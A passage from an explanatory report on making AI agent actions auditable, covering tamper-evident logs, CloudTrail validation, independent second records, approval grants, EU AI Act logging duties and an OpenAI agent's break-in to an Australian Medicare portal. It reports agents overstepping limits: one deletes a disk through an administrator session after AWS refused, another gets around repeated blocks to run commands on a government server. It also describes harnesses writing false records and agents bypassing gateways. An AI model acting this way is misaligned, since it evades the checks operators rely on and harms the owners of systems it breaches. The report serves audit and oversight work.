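|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:32:07, deletes disk 1, success | None | a41c |
| 2 | 10:33:02, tries to delete disk 3, refused | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | 10:40:00, lists the disks, none of the three appears | 7be9 | 03d2 |

Suppose someone changes "refused" to "success" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, c518, which doesn't match the stored 7be9. If the person who made the change also replaces the stored hash with c518, it won't match the 7be9 that entry 3 still contains.

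The editor can then recompute the hash of entry 3, replacing 03d2 and making the chain consistent again. The auditor can detect the edit only with a copy of 03d2 from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. The auditor needs the same copy to detect that someone has deleted entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it.

The chain in the table also has a gap. It has no entry for the script the agent ran at 10:36:05, which very probably deleted disk 3 through Dana's administrator session. If the harness never wrote one, it would have computed the hash of entry 3 from entry 2, as shown. Every hash would match, and so would a copy of 03d2 saved elsewhere at 10:40.

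### Signatures, write-once storage and witnesses

Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a hash chain. The writer signs the entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Someone who edits the file without the private key can't sign the new version. Nian and colleagues rank signing as the highest of four levels of integrity, above hash chains, append-only storage and no protection, because an outsider can check a signature without relying on the system that produced the log. But if the harness has the private key, it can sign false entries too.

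Write-once storage prevents changes instead of exposing them. For logs that a company needs for compliance, AWS recommends S3 Object Lock in Compliance mode, which stops anyone in the customer's account from overwriting or deleting a stored file until its retention period ends. The protection starts when the file arrives, so if a record is kept on a laptop until the evening, someone could change it before it is uploaded.

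An outside party can help expose a log that has been altered and rebuilt. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. However, a vendor could delete an embarrassing day's entries and rebuild the rest of the chain. Kuan therefore proposes checkpoints, in which a party outside the operator's control stores the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals.

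If a witness had stored "3 entries, 03d2" at 10:45, nobody could later have changed the refusal without creating a mismatch. Someone could still change entries made since the last checkpoint. Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a witness service, but the need for one follows from how hash chains work.

| Protection | What it protects | Against whom | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Entries, against edits that leave later hashes unchanged | Someone who can't rebuild the rest of the chain | The holder of the file rebuilds it |
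| Signature | Signed entries | Anyone without the private key | The holder of the key signs a false log |
| Write-once storage | Stored files | Anyone in the account, including administrators | Someone changes the log before it reaches storage |
| Outside witness | Entries up to the latest checkpoint | The operator and the writer of the log | Someone changes entries before the next checkpoint |

None of these protections can restore an entry that the writer left out.

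### CloudTrail's own validation

According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers. Every hour it delivers a digest file, which lists that hour's log files and their hashes. AWS signs each digest and includes the signature of the previous one, so the digests form a chain. Because AWS keeps the private key, a customer's administrator, or an agent with the same access, can't alter a delivered log file and produce a matching signed digest.

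Turning on log file integrity validation creates the digests but doesn't check the logs against them. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* notes that the feature is on by default for new trails made in the web console, so a company may have years of digests that nobody has used. To compare the log files with the digests, an auditor runs the `validate-logs` command. It works only on files that are still where CloudTrail delivered them, so the auditor should run it before moving the originals, or write a separate tool for the copies.

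CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no API activity. That digest contains an empty list of log files, so an auditor can tell a quiet hour from one whose log files somebody deleted. However, the empty list shows only that CloudTrail delivered no log files for that hour. An agent could still have deleted files inside a virtual machine, because CloudTrail doesn't record file operations there.

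The chain can also have breaks. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that log files delivered while validation is off never get a digest. When validation resumes, a new chain begins with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty. An auditor who finds such a digest partway through the audit period should ask who interrupted validation and why. Delivery problems can also make a chain look broken temporarily, because late digests may arrive out of order, so it makes sense to repeat the check before suspecting anyone.

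### False records with valid hashes

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes an agent's record true. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding agent, and changed the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

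That result was predictable, because a chain covers whatever the harness writes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, has a more worrying fault that nobody planted. It accepts only one tool call in each reply from the model. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also saves no record of some calls that it rejects because they contain an argument it doesn't accept.

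In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. The harness had refused to carry out nearly all of the missing calls, so few completed actions were missing. The gaps still matter to an auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried something forbidden.

Such gaps were less common in other harnesses. Dai and colleagues found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. But a record with a gap looks as orderly as one without, so a reader can't tell them apart.

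Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs the agent. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the records. Only three frameworks kept an append-only log for auditing.

Language models did this reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record in any of the sixteen. People checked some of the models' other verdicts but not this one. The sample excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The result concerns what the frameworks provide by default, and an operator can add an outside record.

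### Why integrity cannot establish completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a proof that no protection of this kind can make up for a missing second record. It assumes that the audited party writes the log and may sign it. The party may leave actions out but never invents one. Suppose the claim is that a person approved every deletion, and compare two possible histories:

- The agent deletes disks 1 and 2, both with approval, and the log contains both deletions.
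- The agent deletes disks 1 and 2 with approval and disk 3 without it, and the log contains only the deletions of disks 1 and 2.

The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, its signatures and any checkpoint that a witness took of it. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. The claim is true unless disk 3 was deleted, and the auditor can't tell from the log whether it was, so the only sound verdict is that the claim is undecidable.

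A log that the audited party writes alone can't rule out violations, because the party could have left one out. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers. Financial auditors face the same problem. Their standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record).

The proof is valid, but it depends on the premise that a violation could have happened without changing any independent record. That premise would be false if the agent could reach the disks only through a gateway with its own log, because the gateway would have recorded the deletion of disk 3. The proof also assumes that the log's writer may leave statements out but doesn't invent them. Dai and colleagues' altered version of aider did both, and invented statements only make the claim harder to support.

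### How well readers detect alterations

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice something wrong in an agent's record by giving records to three language models and a group of people. The models were good at working out what had happened, correctly naming the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of 140 runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

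The readers were much worse at detecting changes to the record. The researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. Each reader judged the originals and the altered copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
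| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate overstates its ability to spot changes, because it also called two in five originals altered. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall but still missed about half of the changes. The researchers had refined the alterations over five rounds, until a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. The figures therefore apply to careful changes, and readers would probably catch clumsy ones more often.

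Two of the models also failed to distinguish aider's records with a missing reply from its honest ones. The researchers asked them directly whether each record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 caught the invented statement about tests in all 14 records that contained it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of them, the same number as for the honest records. A suspicious reader could notice that the record contained no test output to support the statement.

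The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label the answer as corroborated if it rested on more than the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written each passage. The share of answers that the models labelled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A company that uses a model to read logs should therefore use ordinary code to determine who wrote each piece of evidence.

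### Reconciliation in both directions

A more reliable check needs a second log of the same actions, kept by a party outside the harness. The auditor can then search each log for entries that the other lacks. If the harness in Dana's run had dropped the entry for the script and added a snapshot of disk 1 that nobody took, the auditor would find the script only in the outside party's log and the snapshot only in the harness's log.

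| Direction | What the auditor finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| From CloudTrail to the agent record | A deletion of disk 3 with no matching tool call | The harness lost the entry, the agent acted outside the harness, or a person used the same role |
| From the agent record to CloudTrail | A snapshot of disk 1 with no matching API call | The harness recorded something false, the request never reached AWS, or the CloudTrail entry hasn't arrived |

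Finding both faults requires checking the logs in both directions. Checking each CloudTrail entry against the agent record finds actions missing from the agent record, and checking each entry in the agent record against CloudTrail finds invented entries. A rewritten entry can appear in both searches, because the true version is missing from the agent record and the false version is missing from CloudTrail.

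A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a record is false. For emails that appear only in a mail gateway's log, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests that the gateway should also record which program sent each one, to help show whether it came from the agent or a person.

The auditor also has to decide which entries should match, because tool calls and API calls don't correspond one to one. It is best to write the matching rules before opening the logs, because an auditor who adds exceptions after finding mismatches can easily explain away a real discrepancy.

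### Tests of an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues built a second logger for coding agents, whose record they called the ledger. It collects data at two points that a harness can't avoid: its exchanges with the model and its actions on the machine. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and another program logs the processes that start and the files that change. A third program then compares the ledger's text with the harness's record to find what the harness left out and what it made up. On the 28 records that aider had falsified, it found all of both.

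The table gives the results of two harder tests, in which the program saw one record at a time and couldn't compare an altered copy with its original.

| Alteration | Found in held-out records from five harnesses | Found in GPT-5.5 records from three harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Added item | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten item | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Removed item | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| All | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |

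The false alarms in these tests show why the rules and their exceptions should be fixed before anyone sees the mismatches. On the held-out records, the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the mismatches. The search for invented or rewritten entries flagged 1 of the 115 unaltered records with every exception in place, but 37 with only the exceptions named beforehand. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they fixed all the rules and exceptions in advance, and the same search flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 because SWE-agent had left real gaps in them.

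A result of zero might also mean that the rules were too lax to flag anything. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, and the program flagged all 199.

They then gave a language model the rules and asked it to add one false item to each of 100 records without being detected. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because it checked only whether the text existed in the ledger. In the disk example, a forger could exploit this by pasting a second copy of Dana's genuine approval before the deletion of disk 3. A stricter rule, which allows each ledger item to account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

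A harness can also give the model false results. The researchers changed one so that it reported a failed test to the model as passed, and the false result entered the ledger through the model's side of the exchange. The other side of the ledger contained the test process's exit code, a number that shows whether a program ended with an error. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The second writer therefore has to record effects as well as the agent's conversation with its model.

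The ledger belongs to the operator, who could in principle rewrite it. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so an auditor can't always rely on this check.

An auditor also can't use the ledger to confirm prompts that the harness itself writes, or the content of a run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model. All the tasks were coding exercises of seven minutes or less, and the researchers tested their own system. The method seems fast enough for wider use, since the proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to a call. As built, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though the researchers calculate that 1.08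 times would be enough.

### The cloud provider as second writer

Cloud providers log changes to a company's resources independently of the harness, so the company already has a second record of them. CloudTrail also records the outcome returned by the service, so an auditor could use it to detect a harness that reported a failed deletion to the model when the deletion had succeeded, much as the exit codes exposed the false test results.

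CloudTrail's validation is especially useful when an outsider has to get the log files from the operator. If Dana's company gives a customer its CloudTrail files and digests, the customer can use AWS's signatures to check whether the files were edited, rather than trusting the company. The company could still hand over the files for only some of its accounts or regions, so the customer should ask for a full list of both.

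A cloud audit log can't provide an independent record of actions that never reach the provider's API, such as commands run inside a virtual machine. It also isn't fully independent if the operator or agent under audit controls its settings. The provider can also have a stake in what the audit finds. Amazon makes both the Kiro agent and the CloudTrail audit log, so an outsider who doubted Amazon's account of the Kiro outage would have reason to want evidence from a source outside Amazon.

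*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends naming a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences and routinely comparing the logs. In the disk example, CloudTrail can be the second writer for the deletions, and the ticket system can be the one for the approvals if the agent can't post under Dana's name. To limit the loss of privacy, the paper advises keeping only the fields that the rule requires.

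### Gateways and the Aegis test

If no outside party records an action, a company can send the agent's calls through a gateway that keeps its own log. The gateway should log what it observes directly, because storing the agent's description would only duplicate the agent's claim. For example, the mail gateway in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* computes the hash of each attachment as it delivers the email, so the auditor doesn't depend on the agent's description of the file.

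Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway with a reported median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls. It blocked every attack and wrongly flagged six of the harmless calls (1.2%). They selected the attacks themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle an attacker who had studied its rules. Even for attacks of the same kind, blocking all 48 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

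If the false alarms occur at random, a run with 59 tool calls has about an even chance of at least one. During long runs, a company would need somebody available to review held calls, or the agent would often have to wait.

These figures measure blocking and speed, but for an audit it matters more whether every relevant call passes through the gateway. An agent that also has a command line and AWS credentials can bypass the gateway and delete a disk. In the GPT-5.5 tests, Dai and colleagues prevented such bypasses by confining each run to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

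A company that routes an agent's cloud requests through a gateway could give the AWS credentials only to the gateway, so that a direct request from the agent would fail. It could then compare the gateway's log with CloudTrail. If CloudTrail recorded a disk deletion under the gateway's role and the gateway's log had no matching entry, then either the gateway failed to log a call or somebody else obtained its credentials.

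## Deciding whether a rule was broken and who must answer for it

Two auditors can read the same reliable logs and still disagree about whether Dana's agent broke its rule. The agent was allowed to delete a disk only if the disk carried the tag "test" and a person had approved the deletion. The ticket system contains no approval for disk 3. One auditor might call that a violation, while the other might accept that Dana could have approved it aloud. They disagree about what counts as approval. If they settle that after reading the logs, they can choose the answer that suits them.

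### Fixing the claim first

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires four decisions before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The method comes from professional auditing, where an auditor accepts an engagement only if suitable criteria exist and evidence can be obtained. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails the first requirement because it names no policy to check.

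Suppose the claim is that every disk the agent deleted on 14 September met the rule. The four decisions might look like this:

| Element | Entry for the disk-cleaning agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Disk rule, version 1: the disk carries the tag "test", and a person has approved the deletion |
| Actions and period | Every disk deletion in the test project on 14 September that matches a tool call or script in the agent record by disk and time |
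| Records and writers | CloudTrail, written by AWS, for deletions and tags; the ticket history, written by the ticket system, for approvals; the agent record, written by the harness, for tool calls |
| Decision rule | Contradicted, supported or undecidable, as defined below |

CloudTrail records the deletion of disk 3 under project-admin, but the deletion counts as the agent's because the disk and time match the agent's script. Without agreement on this test in advance, the company could argue that Dana might have typed the command herself.

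The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one deletion broke the rule. If the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every deletion in scope, and each one met the rule.
- In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

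Adding or removing a tag is an API call that changes a disk's settings, so CloudTrail should have entries for it. If those entries confirm that all three disks were tagged "test" when they were deleted, the verdict depends on the wording of the approval rule.

| | Version 1: "a person has approved the deletion" | Version 2: "a person has approved the deletion beforehand in the ticket system, by disk identifier" |
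|---|---|---|
| Disk 1 | Met the rule | Met the rule |
| Disk 2 | Met the rule | Met the rule |
| Disk 3 | Undecidable | Broke the rule, if the ticket history is complete |
| The whole claim | Undecidable | Contradicted |

The auditor can reach a clear verdict under version 2 because an approval can be in only one place. But if the company adopted version 2 on 20 September, the auditor can't apply it to a run on 14 September. Under version 1, the auditor could ask Dana whether she approved the deletion of disk 3. Her answer would be evidence, but she has a stake in what she says because the deletion very probably went through her administrator session.

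Ideally, a company should make these decisions when it deploys an agent. An auditor who arrives after an incident has usually already heard about some of the evidence, so they should at least take the rule from a dated copy.

### One violation is enough to contradict a claim

Suppose the company has lost its March logs but claims that the agent followed version 2 of the rule all year. If deleting disk 3 broke the rule, the claim is false whatever happened in March. Without that violation, clean logs for the other eleven months still wouldn't support the claim, because a single unapproved deletion in March would make it false.

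CloudTrail logs disk deletions by default, so the auditor can list every deletion in the project, including those made under roles that people share with the agent. The auditor can then match each deletion to an approval or show that the agent didn't make it. Checking a rule about commands inside a virtual machine would require host-level records instead.

The verdict also doesn't show how many violations occurred, since one unapproved deletion among 10,000 contradicts the claim just as a thousand would. Financial auditors use materiality, a threshold below which an error doesn't affect their conclusion, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves materiality and sampling aside. An auditor should therefore report the number of violations along with the verdict. A company that can't promise prior approval for every deletion could make a weaker claim, such as that at least 99.9% of deletions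 had it.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. They measure the effect as the share of a company's rules that an auditor can decide from its records. Suppose a company has four rules for its disk-cleaning agent and logs only the time, principal, operation and target of each call.

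| Rule | Can the auditor decide it? |
|---|---|
| Delete only disks tagged "test" | No, the tag is missing |
| Delete only with prior approval | No, the approval is missing |
| Delete only between 09:00 and 17:00 | Yes |
| Never use an administrator role | Yes |

The company can check two of its four rules. Adding more log entries in the same format wouldn't change that, but adding the disk's tag to each entry would let the company check three.

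Taken literally, the proof by Nian and colleagues is a little too strict for a rule with two conditions. If the disk's tag is missing but a complete ticket history contains no approval, the deletion broke version 2 of the disk rule whatever the tag was. The missing tag only prevents the auditor from finding that the agent complied.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical case in which a law firm's agent emails documents. The firm requires a recorded permission for each email, but the agent's log lists no permission for one of them. The log that should contain that permission was lost when the firm moved its storage. The finding for that email is undecidable because the lost log may have contained the permission. The auditor reports the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

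OpenAI had a failure of this kind in November 2025, when it split one of its services into several smaller ones and misconfigured one of them. Its audit log lost the events for the API operations that had moved to that service. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring of the log, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It opened an incident in February 2026 after customers reported the problem. Unless another record covered the affected operations, a customer using the log to check a rule about them would have to call the rule undecidable for those months.

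### A click, a ticket and a grant

In the email case, a user confirms one email by clicking in the agent's chat window, and the agent sends it to an outside address. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant for the email, which is a permission issued by an authorization server separate from the agent. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant for this email, so sending it broke the policy even though the user clicked to confirm it.

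The agent's own interface logged the user's confirmation click. That record shows that the software registered a confirmation under the user's account, but not necessarily what the user saw or that the agent then sent the same request. If only the agent's side recorded an approval, that record can't support a claim that a person approved the action.

For the disks, a grant might contain the following:

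```
{
  "approved_by": "dana",
  "agent_role": "disk-cleaner",
  "action": "DeleteVolume",
  "targets": ["vol-EXAMPLE1", "vol-EXAMPLE2"],
  "approved_at": "2026-09-14T10:31:50Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-09-14T11:31:50Z"
}
```

This grant doesn't cover disk 3 or the role project-admin. The table compares it with weaker forms of approval.

| Form of approval | Who writes the record | What it connects to Dana's account |
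|---|---|---|
| A click on "Delete unused disks?" | The agent's harness | A confirmation, with no list of disks |
| A ticket comment approving disks 1 and 2 | The ticket system | The two disks, if the agent can't post as Dana |
| A grant | The authorization server | The action, the two disks, the agent's role and a time limit |

Dana's ticket comment is good evidence for an audit, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting another disk. A grant can prevent that if a gateway checks the grant before sending each request to AWS.

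A grant that covers several disks also spares Dana from confirming each one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* favors this over repeated confirmations because people who approve every action may stop reading what they approve. Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood. Dana could approve the deletion of vol-EXAMPLE2 without knowing that the disk contained last year's accounts.

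### What records show about responsibility

Finding that the agent broke its rule doesn't determine who must answer for it. Nian and colleagues include the responsible component, or chain of components, in an audit's verdict. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which shares several authors with their paper, treats legal responsibility as a separate judgement. The two positions are compatible because records can show who contributed to an outcome without showing who is legally responsible for it.

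| Party | What records can show | What they leave to law or contract |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the approvals and the login behind a session | Whether the user took reasonable care |
| Deploying organization | The agent's permissions, the rules in force and the response to alarms | Whether the precautions were adequate, and what it owes people who suffer a loss |
| Developer of the agent or its model | The version, the default settings, the model's output and any request for confirmation | Whether the product was defective, and which risks the developer accepted in its terms |
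| Cloud provider | Which calls it accepted or refused, and under which permissions | Whether the service met its terms, and any limit on compensation |

Several parties contributed to the loss of disk 3. Dana gave the instruction and opened the project-admin session. Her company let the agent run on a laptop where it could use that session, and relied on written instructions to enforce the rule. The model wrote the script, and the agent record has no entry showing that the harness prompted Dana before running it. AWS applied the company's permissions, refusing the deletion under one role and accepting it under another. A change at almost any of these points might have saved the disk, so the sequence of events alone isn't enough to decide how to divide the blame.

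The developer and the deploying organization may also hold different parts of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues say responsibility for agent risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent safe alone. For audits, a company should therefore agree with its suppliers in advance on which records each will keep and when the company can get copies.

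A contract can also settle what happens when records are missing. For example, Dana's company could agree with a customer that a deletion without a recorded approval counts as unapproved. This rule gives the company, which controls the logging, a reason to keep the logs. But it could also make the company pay for a violation that never happened if a storage failure lost the approval record.

### Whether blocking matters more

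For actions that nobody can undo, prevention should come before auditing. Even a perfect audit could only have explained the loss of disk 3, but a gateway that required a matching grant could have saved it by blocking the deletion.

But a block works only on the routes it covers. AWS refused to let disk-cleaner delete disk 3, but the agent very probably used another role instead. Without an audit, the company might never learn about that route, and the next agent could use it too. Nian and colleagues argue that checks before, during and after a run complement each other. Before a run, a company can inspect the agent's code and settings but not its behaviour. During a run, it can stop calls that pass through its controls. Afterwards, it can combine whatever evidence was kept from several systems.

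The component that blocks calls can also produce good audit evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every entry has a field showing whether it was written before, during or after the action. A record written after a deletion can't prove that anyone checked the deletion beforehand. For high-risk systems, the format therefore requires the authorization decision to be recorded before any action that changes something outside the agent.

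An auditor could easily misread these earlier records. Because they are written before the action, "success" in their outcome field means only that the agent had permission to proceed. If AWS then failed to delete the disk, a program that counted successes would report a deletion that never happened. The writer could also give the record a false time. Sharif allows, but doesn't require, a timestamp from an outside service, which makes backdating harder.

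### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers (broadly, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

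These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the logging requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The retention periods belong to the same group of duties for high-risk systems, so they should start on the same dates.

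Many cloud agents will fall outside these rules. Deleting test disks isn't a use listed in Annex III, although an agent that served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could qualify. Even for a high-risk agent, the articles may not secure the evidence an auditor needs. On a plain reading, they cover the logs that the AI system itself generates, which would include the agent record but perhaps not CloudTrail, since AWS generates it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

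Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026. The European draft on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Both standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission publishes a reference to the European one in the EU's Official Journal, systems built to it are presumed under the Act to meet the requirements it covers.

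A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS) in September 2026. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Its minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum with an entry for DeleteVolume that doesn't identify the disk.

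Sharif's audit trail format is also an IETF draft, but it is an individual submission, which anyone can make. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone replaces or adopts it. Its section on the EU AI Act has two errors. Sharif writes that the logging duties start in August 2026, but the EU had already postponed them when he published this version. He also writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but that paragraph of the adopted Act lists what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use.

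The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls itself "not a policy document", and its companion report on agents creates no legal duties. In that report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This fairly summarizes where the drafts are heading, but it goes beyond Article 12, which requires automatic recording and doesn't mention tamper evidence.

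| Document | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems | In force, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Final draft in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Voluntary, with possible indirect force under the Act | Awaiting approval in September 2026 |
| AIMS | None | Working-group draft from September 2026 |
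| *Agent Audit Trail* | None | Individual draft, expiring in February 2027 |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | None | Published in July 2026 |

A contract can make any of the voluntary documents binding between two companies. A customer who writes one into a contract should name the exact version, because the drafts may change.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal that researchers use to get aggregated data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, operates the portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending.

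The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, but Information Age places it around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. Both dates can be right, because it was then late morning on 18 June in California. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June in Australian time would have missed the break-in. The table uses Australian dates.

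| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
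| 19 September | The minister's team informs the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident in its own records of evaluation and training runs, which it was reviewing after the attack on Hugging Face. It told Services Australia that the model could run its own commands on the server, without logging in, by sending them through the portal's public interface. The model had then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access.

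Services Australia had the server and its logs but hadn't noticed the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

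After receiving the email, the agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability with the help of penetration testers, who try to break into systems with permission. This showed that the attack was possible, but not what the agent had done. On 18 September, staff were still reviewing the agency's logs to check that the model's activities were "limited to what was in their notification". This was sensible because OpenAI's email described specific actions to look for. Albanese later said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. That conclusion was based on the investigation so far, and the public had no log entries to check it against.

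In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese describes the agent being blocked repeatedly before it found a way around the blocks. If the portal logged those refusals, a search for repeated refusals followed by a successful request might have found the break-in earlier. Albanese's quoted remarks don't make clear whether his information came from the portal's logs or OpenAI's.

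### What the two halves can settle

The three verdicts help distinguish the public claims about the case. OpenAI's email is enough to contradict some of those claims, because the company had no obvious reason to invent actions that embarrassed it.

| Claim | Verdict from the public statements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read only public information | Contradicted | OpenAI reported that it read internal files and settings |
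| The agent changed nothing on the server | Contradicted | OpenAI reported that it created a test file |
| The agent read no patient records | Undecidable | Support would need a complete record of what the agent read, or proof that it couldn't reach patient records |

The claim about patient records may well be true. Information Age describes the portal as standalone, and if it was fully separate from the systems that store patient records, the agent couldn't have used it to reach those records. Services Australia could use its network settings for June to establish whether the portal was separate. Its server logs would be weaker evidence, since an agent that can run instructions on a server may be able to change that server's logs. OpenAI's statement that it "found no evidence" is appropriately narrower than a claim that the agent read no patient records.

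The government's wording was less careful. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said that nothing so far showed that anyone had accessed, changed or deleted "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". Read literally, this rules out access to any data, although OpenAI had already reported that the agent read program files and settings. The *government of australia* page of the AI Incident Database, which collects reported incidents, includes officials' statements that the agent wrote files to an internal server. That broadly matches OpenAI's report, though OpenAI mentioned only a single test file.

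Accounts of the agent's activity on other websites also changed. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described its contact with three other government websites as apparently "entirely normal", with access only to public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. Both accounts could be accurate if Marles was describing only what the agent obtained. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

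Neither side could have reconstructed the break-in alone. OpenAI's records could show which model acted, what task it had and what it tried, but they contained only the results that the server returned. Services Australia could examine the server for other effects, but it didn't know when to look or whose agent to ask about. To let the recipient match the two sets of evidence, a notice should include exact times in UTC, the network addresses the agent used, the requests it sent and the names of any files it created. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence in a later briefing, but putting these details in the first email would have let staff begin searching immediately.

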